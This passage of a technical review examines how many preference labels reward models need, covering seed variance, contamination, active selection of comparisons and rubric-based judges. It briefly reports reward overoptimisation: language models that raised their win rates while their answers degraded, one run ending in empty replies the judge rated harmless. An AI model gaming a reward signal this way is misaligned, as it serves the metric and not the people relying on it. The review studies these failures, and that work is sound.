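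Other studies report needing much less data to reach a given score. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that learns from both which response people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. The method scored 3.0 points higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, a 1.4-fold gain in data efficiency. On Bai and colleagues' curve, the same three points would be a 7.4-fold gain.

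*CDRRM* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes criteria for each comparison and another applies them. The average score was 85.6 when the model that writes the criteria was trained on 1,000 samples, and 86.0 when it was trained on 12,000. The model that applies the criteria improved up to 3,000 samples and then levelled off. The results for the first model start at 1,000 samples and barely change after that, so they don't show how much the first 1,000 contributed.

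In the largest study, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and used human reviewers, language models and earlier reward models to decide which labels to trust. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on their starting model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the scores, and most of the improvement came in the stage that added the most data. A plateau can therefore come from bad labels and doesn't always mean that a reward model has learned all it can.

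In a single training run, Liu and colleagues found that about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the early version of Skywork-Reward-V2's dataset, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. This result affects the most extreme efficiency claim, Xie and colleagues' multiple of about 370,000. They calculated it by comparing their 70 pairs with all 26 million in the final curated dataset, although far fewer than 26 million might have matched their accuracy. If 290,000 were enough, the multiple would be about 4,000.

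Liu and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2 also allow a rough comparison by type of preference. The first column below shows results for a model trained on 80,000 selected pairs, from *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the project's first version. All three models start from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The last was also trained on 14 million pairs that the curation had rejected, with their labels reversed.

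| RewardBench 2 category | 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs | 40 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 42.5 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 77.6 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Average of all six categories | 73.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to size alone. The safety score was already high with 80,000 pairs and had little room to rise, whereas the curve for SafeRLHF was steep. This may be partly because the safety pairs in the smaller dataset follow a simple rule of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A few labels may be enough to teach that rule, but perhaps not enough for cases where it gives no clear answer. Safety errors still halved between 80,000 and 26 million pairs, from 6.7% to 3.3%.

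### Differences between identical runs

Two reward models trained on the same labels can differ in accuracy because of the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports accuracies of 74.32%, 74.88% and 74.55% for Bradley-Terry reward models trained with three seeds. The best and worst differ by 0.56 percentage points, a gain that would take about 45% more labels on Bai and colleagues' curve.

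The variation can be considerably larger. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the standard deviation across five seeds on RewardBench 2 was about 1.1 points, and 2.5 points when the method chose pairs partly at random. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two runs of the same method typically differ by about 3.5 points. On a curve as flat as Bai and colleagues', a difference that large would look like a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

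Fine-tuning results can vary even more on other language tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of 18.22 and 12.83 on two tasks, which correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 and 3.6 points.

Small effects in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments are open to the same doubt. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say may be within the randomness of training. In another experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the labels, which raised the score by 0.4 points, but models trained on the three sets of pairs used in that experiment had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain when reviewers had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools is much more convincing.

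### Labels that the count leaves out

A project can train on very few labels and still use thousands to choose its settings. Developers need labelled pairs to pick the learning rate, decide when to stop training or find the best wording for a judge's instructions, and they often leave these validation labels out of the total.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much performance drops when prompts and training settings are chosen without extra labelled examples. They tested nine language models on various factual relations, such as where a person was born, using five examples of each relation and about a dozen ways of wording the question. Earlier work had picked the best wording using many held-out examples. When Perez and colleagues picked it using only the five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower on average. For most model sizes,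 the chosen wording had only about a 56% chance of beating the average one. In a separate test of a method that fine-tunes the model, choosing the training settings without extra labels lowered performance by 2% to 10%.

They conclude that a method tuned on validation data should be compared with an ordinary method given the same total number of training and validation labels. Suppose a new reward model uses 100 training labels and matches a baseline that used 20,000, and each project also used 2,000 labels to choose settings. The new model used 200 times fewer training labels, but only about 10 times fewer labels in total (2,100 versus 22,000).

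Liu and colleagues used human-verified labels both to curate their 290,000 pairs and to select the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training. A developer starting from nothing would have to pay for those labels too. For a developer who already has the curated data and is deciding how much of it to use, 290,000 is the right number.

Setting aside labels for validation is harder when preferences are rare. A developer with 50 labels about a rare kind of request has to split them between training and checking settings, which leaves few for either. Tuning on ordinary pairs avoids the shortage but selects the settings that work best for ordinary preferences.

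### Overlap between training data and tests

A model can also seem to learn from few labels if its training data includes the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model trained on 15,000 clean samples with one trained on 13,735 samples that included six benchmarks, repeated three times. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. On two of them, it also beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean samples, an apparent 87-fold gain in data efficiency. These were reasoning models, but the mechanism is not specific to them.

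Some data used for preference learning overlaps with evaluation data. Lambert lists several cases in popular training sets, including prompts in UltraFeedback that also appear in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and prompts in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, that also appear in safety evaluations. The overlap with safety evaluations makes claims about safety especially hard to support, because a reward model may do well on dangerous requests from its training data and still fail on new ones.

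Liu and colleagues checked for contamination more carefully than most. They removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter matches in the responses as well and found no further contamination. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, since many earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from other well-known tests.

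Training and test pairs can also be too similar without any pair appearing twice. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns from the first 130 examples in each RewardBench category and is tested on the rest. This is a fair test of how fast the method adapts to a particular collection, but the method can also learn that collection's quirks from the examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 determined some of RewardBench's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The best models also score above 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

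### What an average curve can and cannot settle

A curve of average accuracy against number of labels is the right evidence for a developer deciding whether to buy another 50,000 labels of the same kind. It can also show that one method needs fewer labels than another, provided that both are evaluated on the same test pairs with several seeds and all their labels are counted. The evidence that adding labels brings diminishing returns for ordinary preferences is strong, since it comes from several research groups and from both human and model-generated labels.

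Average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors have something in common. Bai and colleagues tested their largest reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right 86% of the time, compared with a reported average of 75% for people. In all three of its very confident mistakes, it scored a misleading answer that sounded thorough above an honest admission of ignorance. This pattern could be dangerous with health questions.

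Accuracy also doesn't show how far apart a reward model scores two answers. When Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the training labels, accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of them were wrong, but the models' predicted probabilities had moved towards 50% well before that point. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore give a dangerous answer very different penalties.

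Developers who aim for the best average may remove the labels that matter most for safety. *Skywork-Reward* reports that adding a set of adversarial safety pairs, built from prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, lowered accuracy on general preferences by more than it improved safety. Its developers therefore discarded every adversarial pair that an earlier version of the model ranked incorrectly and kept the rest. This raised the safety scores with almost no loss in average accuracy, and it helped reduce the dataset from 378,000 pairs to 80,000.

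## Experiments that choose which comparisons to label

Learning curves from randomly drawn pairs may understate how much a reward model can learn from a few labels, because developers can also choose which comparisons people label. Researchers call this active learning. People usually label the pairs whose outcome the partly trained model predicts least confidently. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that one comparison yields at most one bit of information. A comparison yields much less if the model could already predict its outcome.

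Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the largest claims for this approach. They measured a tenfold gain and projected a thousandfold gain. They put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold.

### How the method works

The method trains a reward model and a language model together. Both start from a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, with nine billion parameters and no previous RLHF. Training uses batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and an algorithm picks one pair to label. The method immediately updates the reward model with the new labels, then uses the reward model's scores to update the language model before the next batch.

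This is online training. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes every labeled response, and developers train the reward model before the language model. The offline reward model therefore gets no labels on the better responses that the language model later learns to write.

The reward model has a main head and 100 extra heads for choosing pairs. Each extra head is a small neural network that takes the same internal state of the base model as input and produces its own score. Part of each head keeps its random initial weights, so the heads' scores differ from the start, and the rest of the head is trained on the labels. The extra heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

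For every pair, each head z gives a probability that a person would choose the first response. The algorithm picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

$$(A^*,B^*) = \arg\max_{A,B}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\left[P_z(A \text{ preferred to } B)\right]$$

If half the heads put the probability at 90% and half at 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all put it at 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would add little information because every head already predicts a toss-up. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

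The language model then learns from pairs of responses. For each response A compared with B, training makes A more or less likely according to the signal

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters training in both orders, and without the nudge the two signals would cancel exactly, so training would push the worse response down as hard as it pushes the better one up. The nudge makes the signals add up to 2ε, which slightly favours the responses the model already writes. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The nudge prevented this collapse without a lower learning rate, although the paper supports this only with experiments and offers no theory.

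The language model also trains on responses that nobody has labelled. In every cycle it answers a second batch of 64 prompts, and only the reward model scores these answers. Each label therefore affects far more responses than the two it compares.

### What the experiment measured

The experiment used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and science. A reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the labels. It scored the two responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability that one would be preferred, and picked the preferred response at random according to that probability.

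For each evaluation prompt, the same simulator estimated the probability that the trained model's answer would be preferred to the starting model's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, calls this measured gain solid but notes that the whole study depends on one simulator.

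Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reasonable argument for using the same judge in training and testing. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, they argue that a developer normally wants to satisfy the people who supplied the labels, so changing the judge would test a situation that rarely happens. The tenfold gain is therefore a fair measure of how quickly the method learns one set of preferences.

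The evidence is weaker for preferences that the simulator itself may get wrong. A language model that learned to repeat the simulator's mistakes about dangerous advice would get a higher win rate. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same group, used a similar simulator that matched human labels on about 75% of helpfulness pairs and 75% of harmlessness pairs. Some of the mismatches will be due to noise in the human labels, but the accuracy figures don't show how many.

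Asghari and colleagues report a single average win rate for each method and no separate result for safety prompts, so the tenfold gain may not hold for safety preferences.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

For the projection, Asghari and colleagues fitted this formula to the win rates of offline RLHF and of their own method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b determines how fast the rest of the gap to 100% closes. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that match n online ones:

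$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{online}}}\right)^{b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

Dividing by n gives the data-efficiency gain, which is proportional to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}$$

If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at tenfold however many labels either method used. In the projection, the gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000, while the number of online labels rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million. The gain must therefore grow as the number of online labels raised to the power log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, which makes the online exponent about 2.2 times the offline one. The thousandfold figure depends on this difference continuing far beyond the data, with the offline curve extrapolated 5,000-fold, from 200,000 labels to one billion.

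The formula also fixes the ceiling of both curves at 100%, which is probably too high for this measure. When the starting model's answer is already as good as possible, the trained model can at best tie with it, which counts as 50%. This could easily happen with a prompt that asks for a one-word answer. If it happens on a fifth of the prompts, no method can exceed 90%.

An invented example shows how much the ceiling matters. In it, offline RLHF has a win rate of 62.2% with 20,000 labels and 70% with 200,000, while the online method has 70% and 81.8% with the same label counts. If both ceilings are 100%, curves fitted to these win rates give the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and roughly the thousandfold gain at one million. The table shows both curves refitted to the same four win rates with other ceilings.

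| Offline ceiling | Online ceiling | Offline labels needed to match 1 million online | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| 100% | 90% | 300 million | 300 |
| 90% | 100% | 200 billion | 200,000 |
| 85% | 100% | No number is enough | Infinite |

Between 20,000 and 200,000 labels, changing a curve's ceiling shifts the curve by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to detect with 1,000 evaluation prompts. A lower ceiling can make the gain larger or smaller. If both methods share a ceiling of 90%, the gain is larger because offline RLHF needs more labels to catch up along the flattest part of its curve. The gain is smaller if only the online method levels off early.

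The ceilings could well differ. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every method seemed to level off, but some did so at much higher win rates than others. Those reward models trained only a small head on a fixed base model, whereas the newer method also trains the base, so its curve may keep rising for longer. No measurements so far show how much longer. The thousandfold gain is a hypothesis about average win rates, and even if it is correct, the ratio of exponents could be quite different for a small group of safety prompts.

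### Where random choice did as well

In April 2026, a month after the DeepMind paper, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's data, and general instruction-following.

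They trained the language model with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities supply an implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made much more likely than they were at the start. In each round, the current model wrote several responses per prompt, and they chose which pairs to label either at random or with an active rule. The active rule first picked the prompts with the most unpredictable responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

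Oh and colleagues also varied the judge. They used a weak reward model called DeBERTa, a strong one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, a safety-specific one called Beaver, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows harmlessness results for two of the judges, averaged over three random seeds. Capability is the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and its change is in percentage points.

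| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability change, random | Capability change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
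| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Across all the judges, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve harmlessness comparisons. Over all three tasks, random selection had the higher rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. These results make a large, general advantage for this active rule unlikely, but they don't show that random selection is better, because many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

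Win rates also rose while the models got worse. With DeBERTa as judge on harmlessness, the Qwen model trained on random pairs won 97.9% of comparisons but lost 5.3 points of capability. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with the same judge responded with a remark about a presidential election. In a run with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B's win rate rose above 70% while its answers grew shorter, until all 16 that the researchers sampled were empty, and so harmless but useless. These are cases of overoptimisation, and they would have looked like successes if the researchers had reported only win rates.

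Active selection did help Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs and the Beaver judge, the model lost an average of 9.6 points of capability across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9. This is roughly what would result if one run lost nearly 30 points and the other two almost none. With active selection, capability barely changed. The result was similar with DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection can stabilise fragile training, even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

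Their instruction-following results make even this uncertain. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either method. Each condition had only three seeds, so a single collapse can determine which method looks safer.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training, 181 seconds against 9. The extra time is a serious drawback when a cheap model supplies the labels, but it matters much less when clinicians do, because three minutes on a graphics processor costs little compared with a batch of expert judgements.

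### Why both results can be right

The tenfold gain and the null result were measured against different baselines. Asghari and colleagues compare their method with offline RLHF, while Oh and colleagues' random baseline is online, so it also benefits from fresh responses. Asghari and colleagues also tested something closer to that baseline, an online version that labels a random pair from the 16 responses. It did much better than offline RLHF but worse than the full method, so choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain.

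The rules for choosing pairs are also nearly opposite. Asghari and colleagues pick the pair on which the heads disagree most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses uncertainty to choose prompts, but then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, for which the model already strongly favours one response. The failure of this rule is weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement.

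DPO may also have affected the results. Asghari and colleagues tried updating a language model without a reward model and got win rates well below those of their online method. Oh and colleagues also trained smaller models, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and tested one active rule. They acknowledge that other rules or much larger models might give different results.

Other experiments confirm that the choice of rule matters, but they disagree about which rule is best. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that picking the pair with the greatest variance worked well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and picks the response each one scores highest, so it concentrates on responses that might be the best. With about 3,000 labels, it reached the win rate that random choice reached with 30,000.

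In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. The best rules picked pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality, and they matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The responses came from 30 language models of very different ability, so a large predicted difference probably often reflected a real one. When a single model writes all the responses, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the differences may be smaller and the predictions less reliable.

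The two studies also used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues had their reward model pick the best of 100 responses, so it needed to recognise excellent answers but did not have to score bad ones precisely. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tested how well reward models ranked good responses above bad ones. Safety depends heavily on that ability, so a rule that finds the best answers with few labels could still leave a reward model poor at recognising dangerous ones.

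### Does uncertainty lead to critical pairs?

The heads should disagree more on unfamiliar subjects, because few labels have trained them to give the same answer. An algorithm that chose prompts as well as responses could then devote more of the labeling budget to rare subjects.

The DeepMind method doesn't choose which prompts to label, and Asghari and colleagues leave that to future work. Every prompt gets one label, in random order, so a subject gets labels in proportion to how often it appears. If 0.05% of the prompts showed signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages, 200,000 labels would include about 100 on that subject, and 20,000 would include about 10. For the tenfold gain to extend to these conversations, each of those 10 labels would have to teach the model as much as 10 offline labels, or labels on other subjects would have to make up the difference.

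The rule that Oh and colleagues tested chooses prompts, but its measure of uncertainty may make it pass over dangerous ones. The measure is high when the model gives low probability to its own responses, so a prompt gets a low score if the model gives almost the same harmful answer every time. The formula also adds up uncertainty over the whole response, which favours prompts with long answers.

Both algorithms can choose only from the prompts they are given. If the collection contains no questions about combining two particular medicines, the algorithms can't select any, however they measure uncertainty. A developer who wants labels on rare dangers has to seek out prompts about them, as Anthropic did.

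Confident errors are harder to deal with. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing how well reward models estimate their own uncertainty, defines them using a range of plausible scores for each response, such as the average of several heads' scores plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. A prediction is confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The confident-false rate is the share of test pairs on which the model is both confident and wrong.

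Selection by disagreement is poorly suited to finding these pairs. Suppose the 16 responses to a health question include a dangerous one that seems thorough, and all 100 heads give it a 95% chance of beating any of the good ones. The variance for those pairs is zero. If two of the good responses differ in style, and half the heads give the first a 70% chance of winning while the other half give it 30%, the variance for that pair is 0.04. People are then asked to compare the two styles, and the dangerous response goes unlabelled, though a single label could have revealed the error. The very confident mistakes of Anthropic's reward model were of this kind.

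Agreement among heads is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained models, because the heads share a base model. If the base model's internal state doesn't distinguish a safe dose from a fatal one, none of the heads can. *RewardUQ* reports that model size and starting point affected performance more than other design choices. Most earlier work started from general pretrained models and could have done better with models already tuned to score responses. That tuning also uses preference labels, which should be counted in the total.

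Some newer rules rely even more on the model's confidence. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that labelling the most uncertain pairs wastes effort, because the winner can be clear even when the size of its lead is uncertain. For example, a response that plausibly leads another by anywhere from 1 to 9 points is clearly ahead. Their methods therefore concentrate on near-ties, such as a pair where the plausible lead runs only from −0.5 to 0.5 but the winner is unknown.

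Their goal of ranking every pair in a collection correctly with high probability, rather than just doing well on average, is attractive for rare preferences because it includes unusual pairs. But the proof assumes that some weighting of the model's features reproduces people's true preferences. If the features omit something important, the range can lie entirely on the wrong side of zero, and the rule treats the wrong ranking as settled. Near-ties are also often the pairs where a mistake does the least harm. None of these rules accounts for the harm an error would do, so a developer who cares about stakes has to reserve labels for high-stakes pairs whether or not the model is uncertain about them.

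### When nearly everyone agrees

Many safety preferences are lopsided. Almost everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, and Chen and colleagues show why such preferences cause trouble for methods that learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large difference in score hardly changes the probability of winning once that probability is close to 100%. If p is the probability that the better response wins, a small error in p becomes a much larger error in the score:

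$$\text{error in score} \approx \frac{\text{error in } p}{p(1-p)}$$

The number of labels needed to measure a single pair's difference in score to a given precision is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Difference in score | Chance that the worse response wins | Labels needed, relative to an equal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 101 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 2,026 |

In these cases, a few labels are enough to learn which response is better, since they will almost certainly agree. Estimating how much better it is takes far more labels, and the number grows exponentially with the difference. Comparisons already leave out how much is at stake, and here they also provide little information about the size of the preference.

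Lopsided comparisons can also hide differences between acceptable answers. Suppose answer A is excellent, B leaves out a warning, and C is dangerous, with scores of 6, 5 and 0. A beats C 99.75% of the time and B beats C 99.33% of the time, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 8,000 labels. Comparing A with B directly would take only about 35, because A wins 73% of the time. A method that always compares new responses with those of a weak starting model therefore uses most of its labels on comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain.

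Chen and colleagues' solution, called SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages. The language model first learns to beat the starting model, then the improved version becomes the next opponent, and so on. Training also rewards the model for trying responses that might beat the current opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows at most with the seventh power of the range of scores, whereas all earlier guarantees grew exponentially. Doubling the range still multiplies the bound by 128.

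The measured improvement was much smaller than the theoretical one. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using another reward model as judge. On held-out prompts from the training collection, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for online DPO with no special exploration. They didn't test safety preferences separately.

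Another of their experiments shows that high win rates can fail to distinguish between models. After two rounds, a model trained on comparisons between its own responses beat the starting model 87.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a model trained on comparisons with the starting model's responses. Yet the judge's average scores for the two models' answers differed by 0.74 points. The thousandfold projection also uses the win rate against a weak opponent, and this measure could miss a similar difference in how well two models handle dangerous requests.

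Stronger opponents have a drawback for safety. As both responses improve, fewer labelled pairs contain a seriously dangerous answer, so the labels provide more information about small differences between good answers and less about the worst ones. A reward model still has to score the worst answers correctly if a language model produces them, perhaps in reply to a kind of request that training didn't cover.

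## Comparisons with models that saw no preference labels

A model can be accurate after few labels because developers chose the comparisons well, or because it was already accurate. A pretrained language model has processed a vast amount of text about good and bad answers, and a developer can ask it to compare two responses before collecting any preference pairs. Its score as a judge is the zero-label baseline. Subtracting this baseline from the final score gives the improvement that could have come from the labels or from anything else the method changed.

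Suppose two reward models each reach 90% accuracy with 100 labels, while a conventional reward model needs 100,000. Both have a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency. But if the first model's base scored 50% as a judge and the second's scored 88%, the labels added at most 40 points to the first and at most two to the second. Only the first result suggests that 100 labels could teach a preference that pretraining missed.

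A zero-label baseline means only that the study itself added no preference labels. Most of the models in these experiments are chat models, which developers normally tune on preference data before release, and projects such as WorldPM make large-scale preference training a separate stage. Some of the safety judgement that a zero-label score measures therefore probably comes from earlier labels, which the study's count doesn't include.

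### Turning 70 pairs into rules

In the 70-pair method of Xie and colleagues, the language model Qwen3-32B writes rubrics, which are criteria for good answers, and a judge model reads them before comparing two responses. The method does not train any network.

To write a rubric, Qwen3-32B drafts an explanation of why the preferred response in one labelled pair is better, then uses the draft to judge the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the draft and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, accuracy rose from 86.1% in the early rounds to 95.8% at the end.

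The next step removes repetition. Another model turns each rubric into a vector that represents its meaning, and an algorithm keeps adding the rubric that most increases the "coding rate" of the set:

$$C(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}|R|}\,E^{\top}E\right)$$

Here E holds the vectors, |R| is the number of rubrics and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The rate is high when the vectors point in many different directions. If every vector has length one, a single rubric gives a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a rubric with an unrelated meaning instead raises it to 1.10.

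The method processes ten pairs at a time and stops once two batches in a row add almost nothing, which happened after seven batches. About 60 rubrics remained, and Xie and colleagues grouped them under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, complete coverage, and fidelity to the context.

They conclude that the rest of the data mostly repeats the same principles. This may be true of ordinary preferences, but the stopping rule is a poor test for rare ones. If a kind of preference makes up 5% of the pairs, there is a 36% chance that two batches of ten contain no example of it. At 1%, there is a 49% chance that none of the 70 pairs contains an example. At 0.05%, the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts, that chance is 97%.

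### What the 70 pairs added

The main comparison is on RewardBench 2. The first five rows below use the same judge, Qwen3-8B. The two ready-made prompts are instructions that people wrote for other evaluations of chat models.

| Judge or reward model | Preference pairs used | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain instructions | 0 | 74.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench prompt | 0 | 73.40 |
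| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard prompt | 0 | 78.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, labelled examples in the prompt | 5 | 72.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubrics | 70 | 80.91 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.20 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 40 million | 86.50 |

Qwen3-8B scored 74.37 without any rubric and 80.91 with the rubrics, a gain of 6.54 points. The gain over the better of the two ready-made prompts was 1.98 points. Both gains are probably real, because the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.38 when Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different pairs.

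The Arena-Hard prompt also beat Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, and it used no preference pairs, so the calculation behind the 370,000-fold claim would give it an infinite saving. The 370,000 figure therefore mostly reflects how good a judge Qwen3-8B already was, and it can't be used to predict how many labels a preference unknown to Qwen3-8B would need.

Even the lead over Skywork is uncertain, because the scores seem to use different averages. Liu and colleagues' published scores for the Skywork models weight the six categories of RewardBench 2 equally. Xie and colleagues report an overall score of 82.27 for Qwen3-32B with rubrics, which matches an average weighted by the number of test cases in each category. The equally weighted average is 79.4. If Qwen3-8B's score dropped by the same 2.9 points, it would be 78.0, about level with Skywork's 78.20, and the Arena-Hard prompt would probably fall slightly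 behind. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between the Qwen3-8B judges.

Some of the remaining 1.98 to 6.54 points may not come from the labels either. Qwen3-32B generated the rubrics, so the smaller judge also had guidance from a larger model. The source of the labels made little difference. Rubrics from human-labelled pairs averaged 84.60 over four benchmarks, and rubrics from pairs scored by GPT-4 averaged 84.42. Reversing half of the labels at random before generating the rubrics could isolate their effect. If the score stayed near 80.91, most of the improvement would have come from giving the judge a detailed checklist.

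The labels probably had some value beyond this. On the older RewardBench, the Arena-Hard prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 92.93 to 85.63, so a developer would need labelled pairs to find out where that prompt helps. Across the four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.84 with plain instructions, 82.25 with the Arena-Hard prompt and 84.60 with the rubrics, while Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 81.98. The rubrics' advantage also depends on the judge. On RewardBench 2, the Arena-Hard prompt scored higher than the rubrics with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B but lower with the other four judges.

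### When the judge starts lower

Llama-3.1-8B is about the same size as Qwen3-8B, but its results give much less support to the idea that a few dozen pairs can replace millions. With plain instructions it scored 43.80 on RewardBench 2. Adding rubrics raised the score by about two points, to 45.36 with rubrics from HelpSteer3 and 46.23 with rubrics from the GPT-4 labels. The Skywork reward model built on a Llama of the same version and size, and trained conventionally on 40 million pairs, scored 86.50, about 43 points above Llama with plain instructions.

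Xie and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call their method a "performance multiplier" that can't replace the base model's abilities. The 86.50 also shows that large datasets contain useful information the rubrics don't capture. It is almost six points above the best Qwen3-8B result and close to the 86.90 that the much stronger Claude-4-Sonnet reached with the same rubrics.

Llama's low starting score doesn't prove that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A model can represent the difference between two answers internally and still be bad at following a judge's instructions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a central difficulty, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. The zero-label baseline measures what a developer gets without labels, but it may understate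 what the base model has learned.

### Safety without safety rules

Xie and colleagues break down their safety results for Qwen3-32B. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, separates harmful requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones it should answer.

| Test | Plain instructions | Learned rubrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 94.68 | 96.64 | +1.96 |
| RM-Bench, should answer | 85.42 | 85.35 | −0.07 |
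| RM-Bench, should refuse, hard cases | 91.55 | 95.19 | +3.64 |
| RM-Bench, should answer, hard cases | 68.58 | 72.61 | +4.03 |
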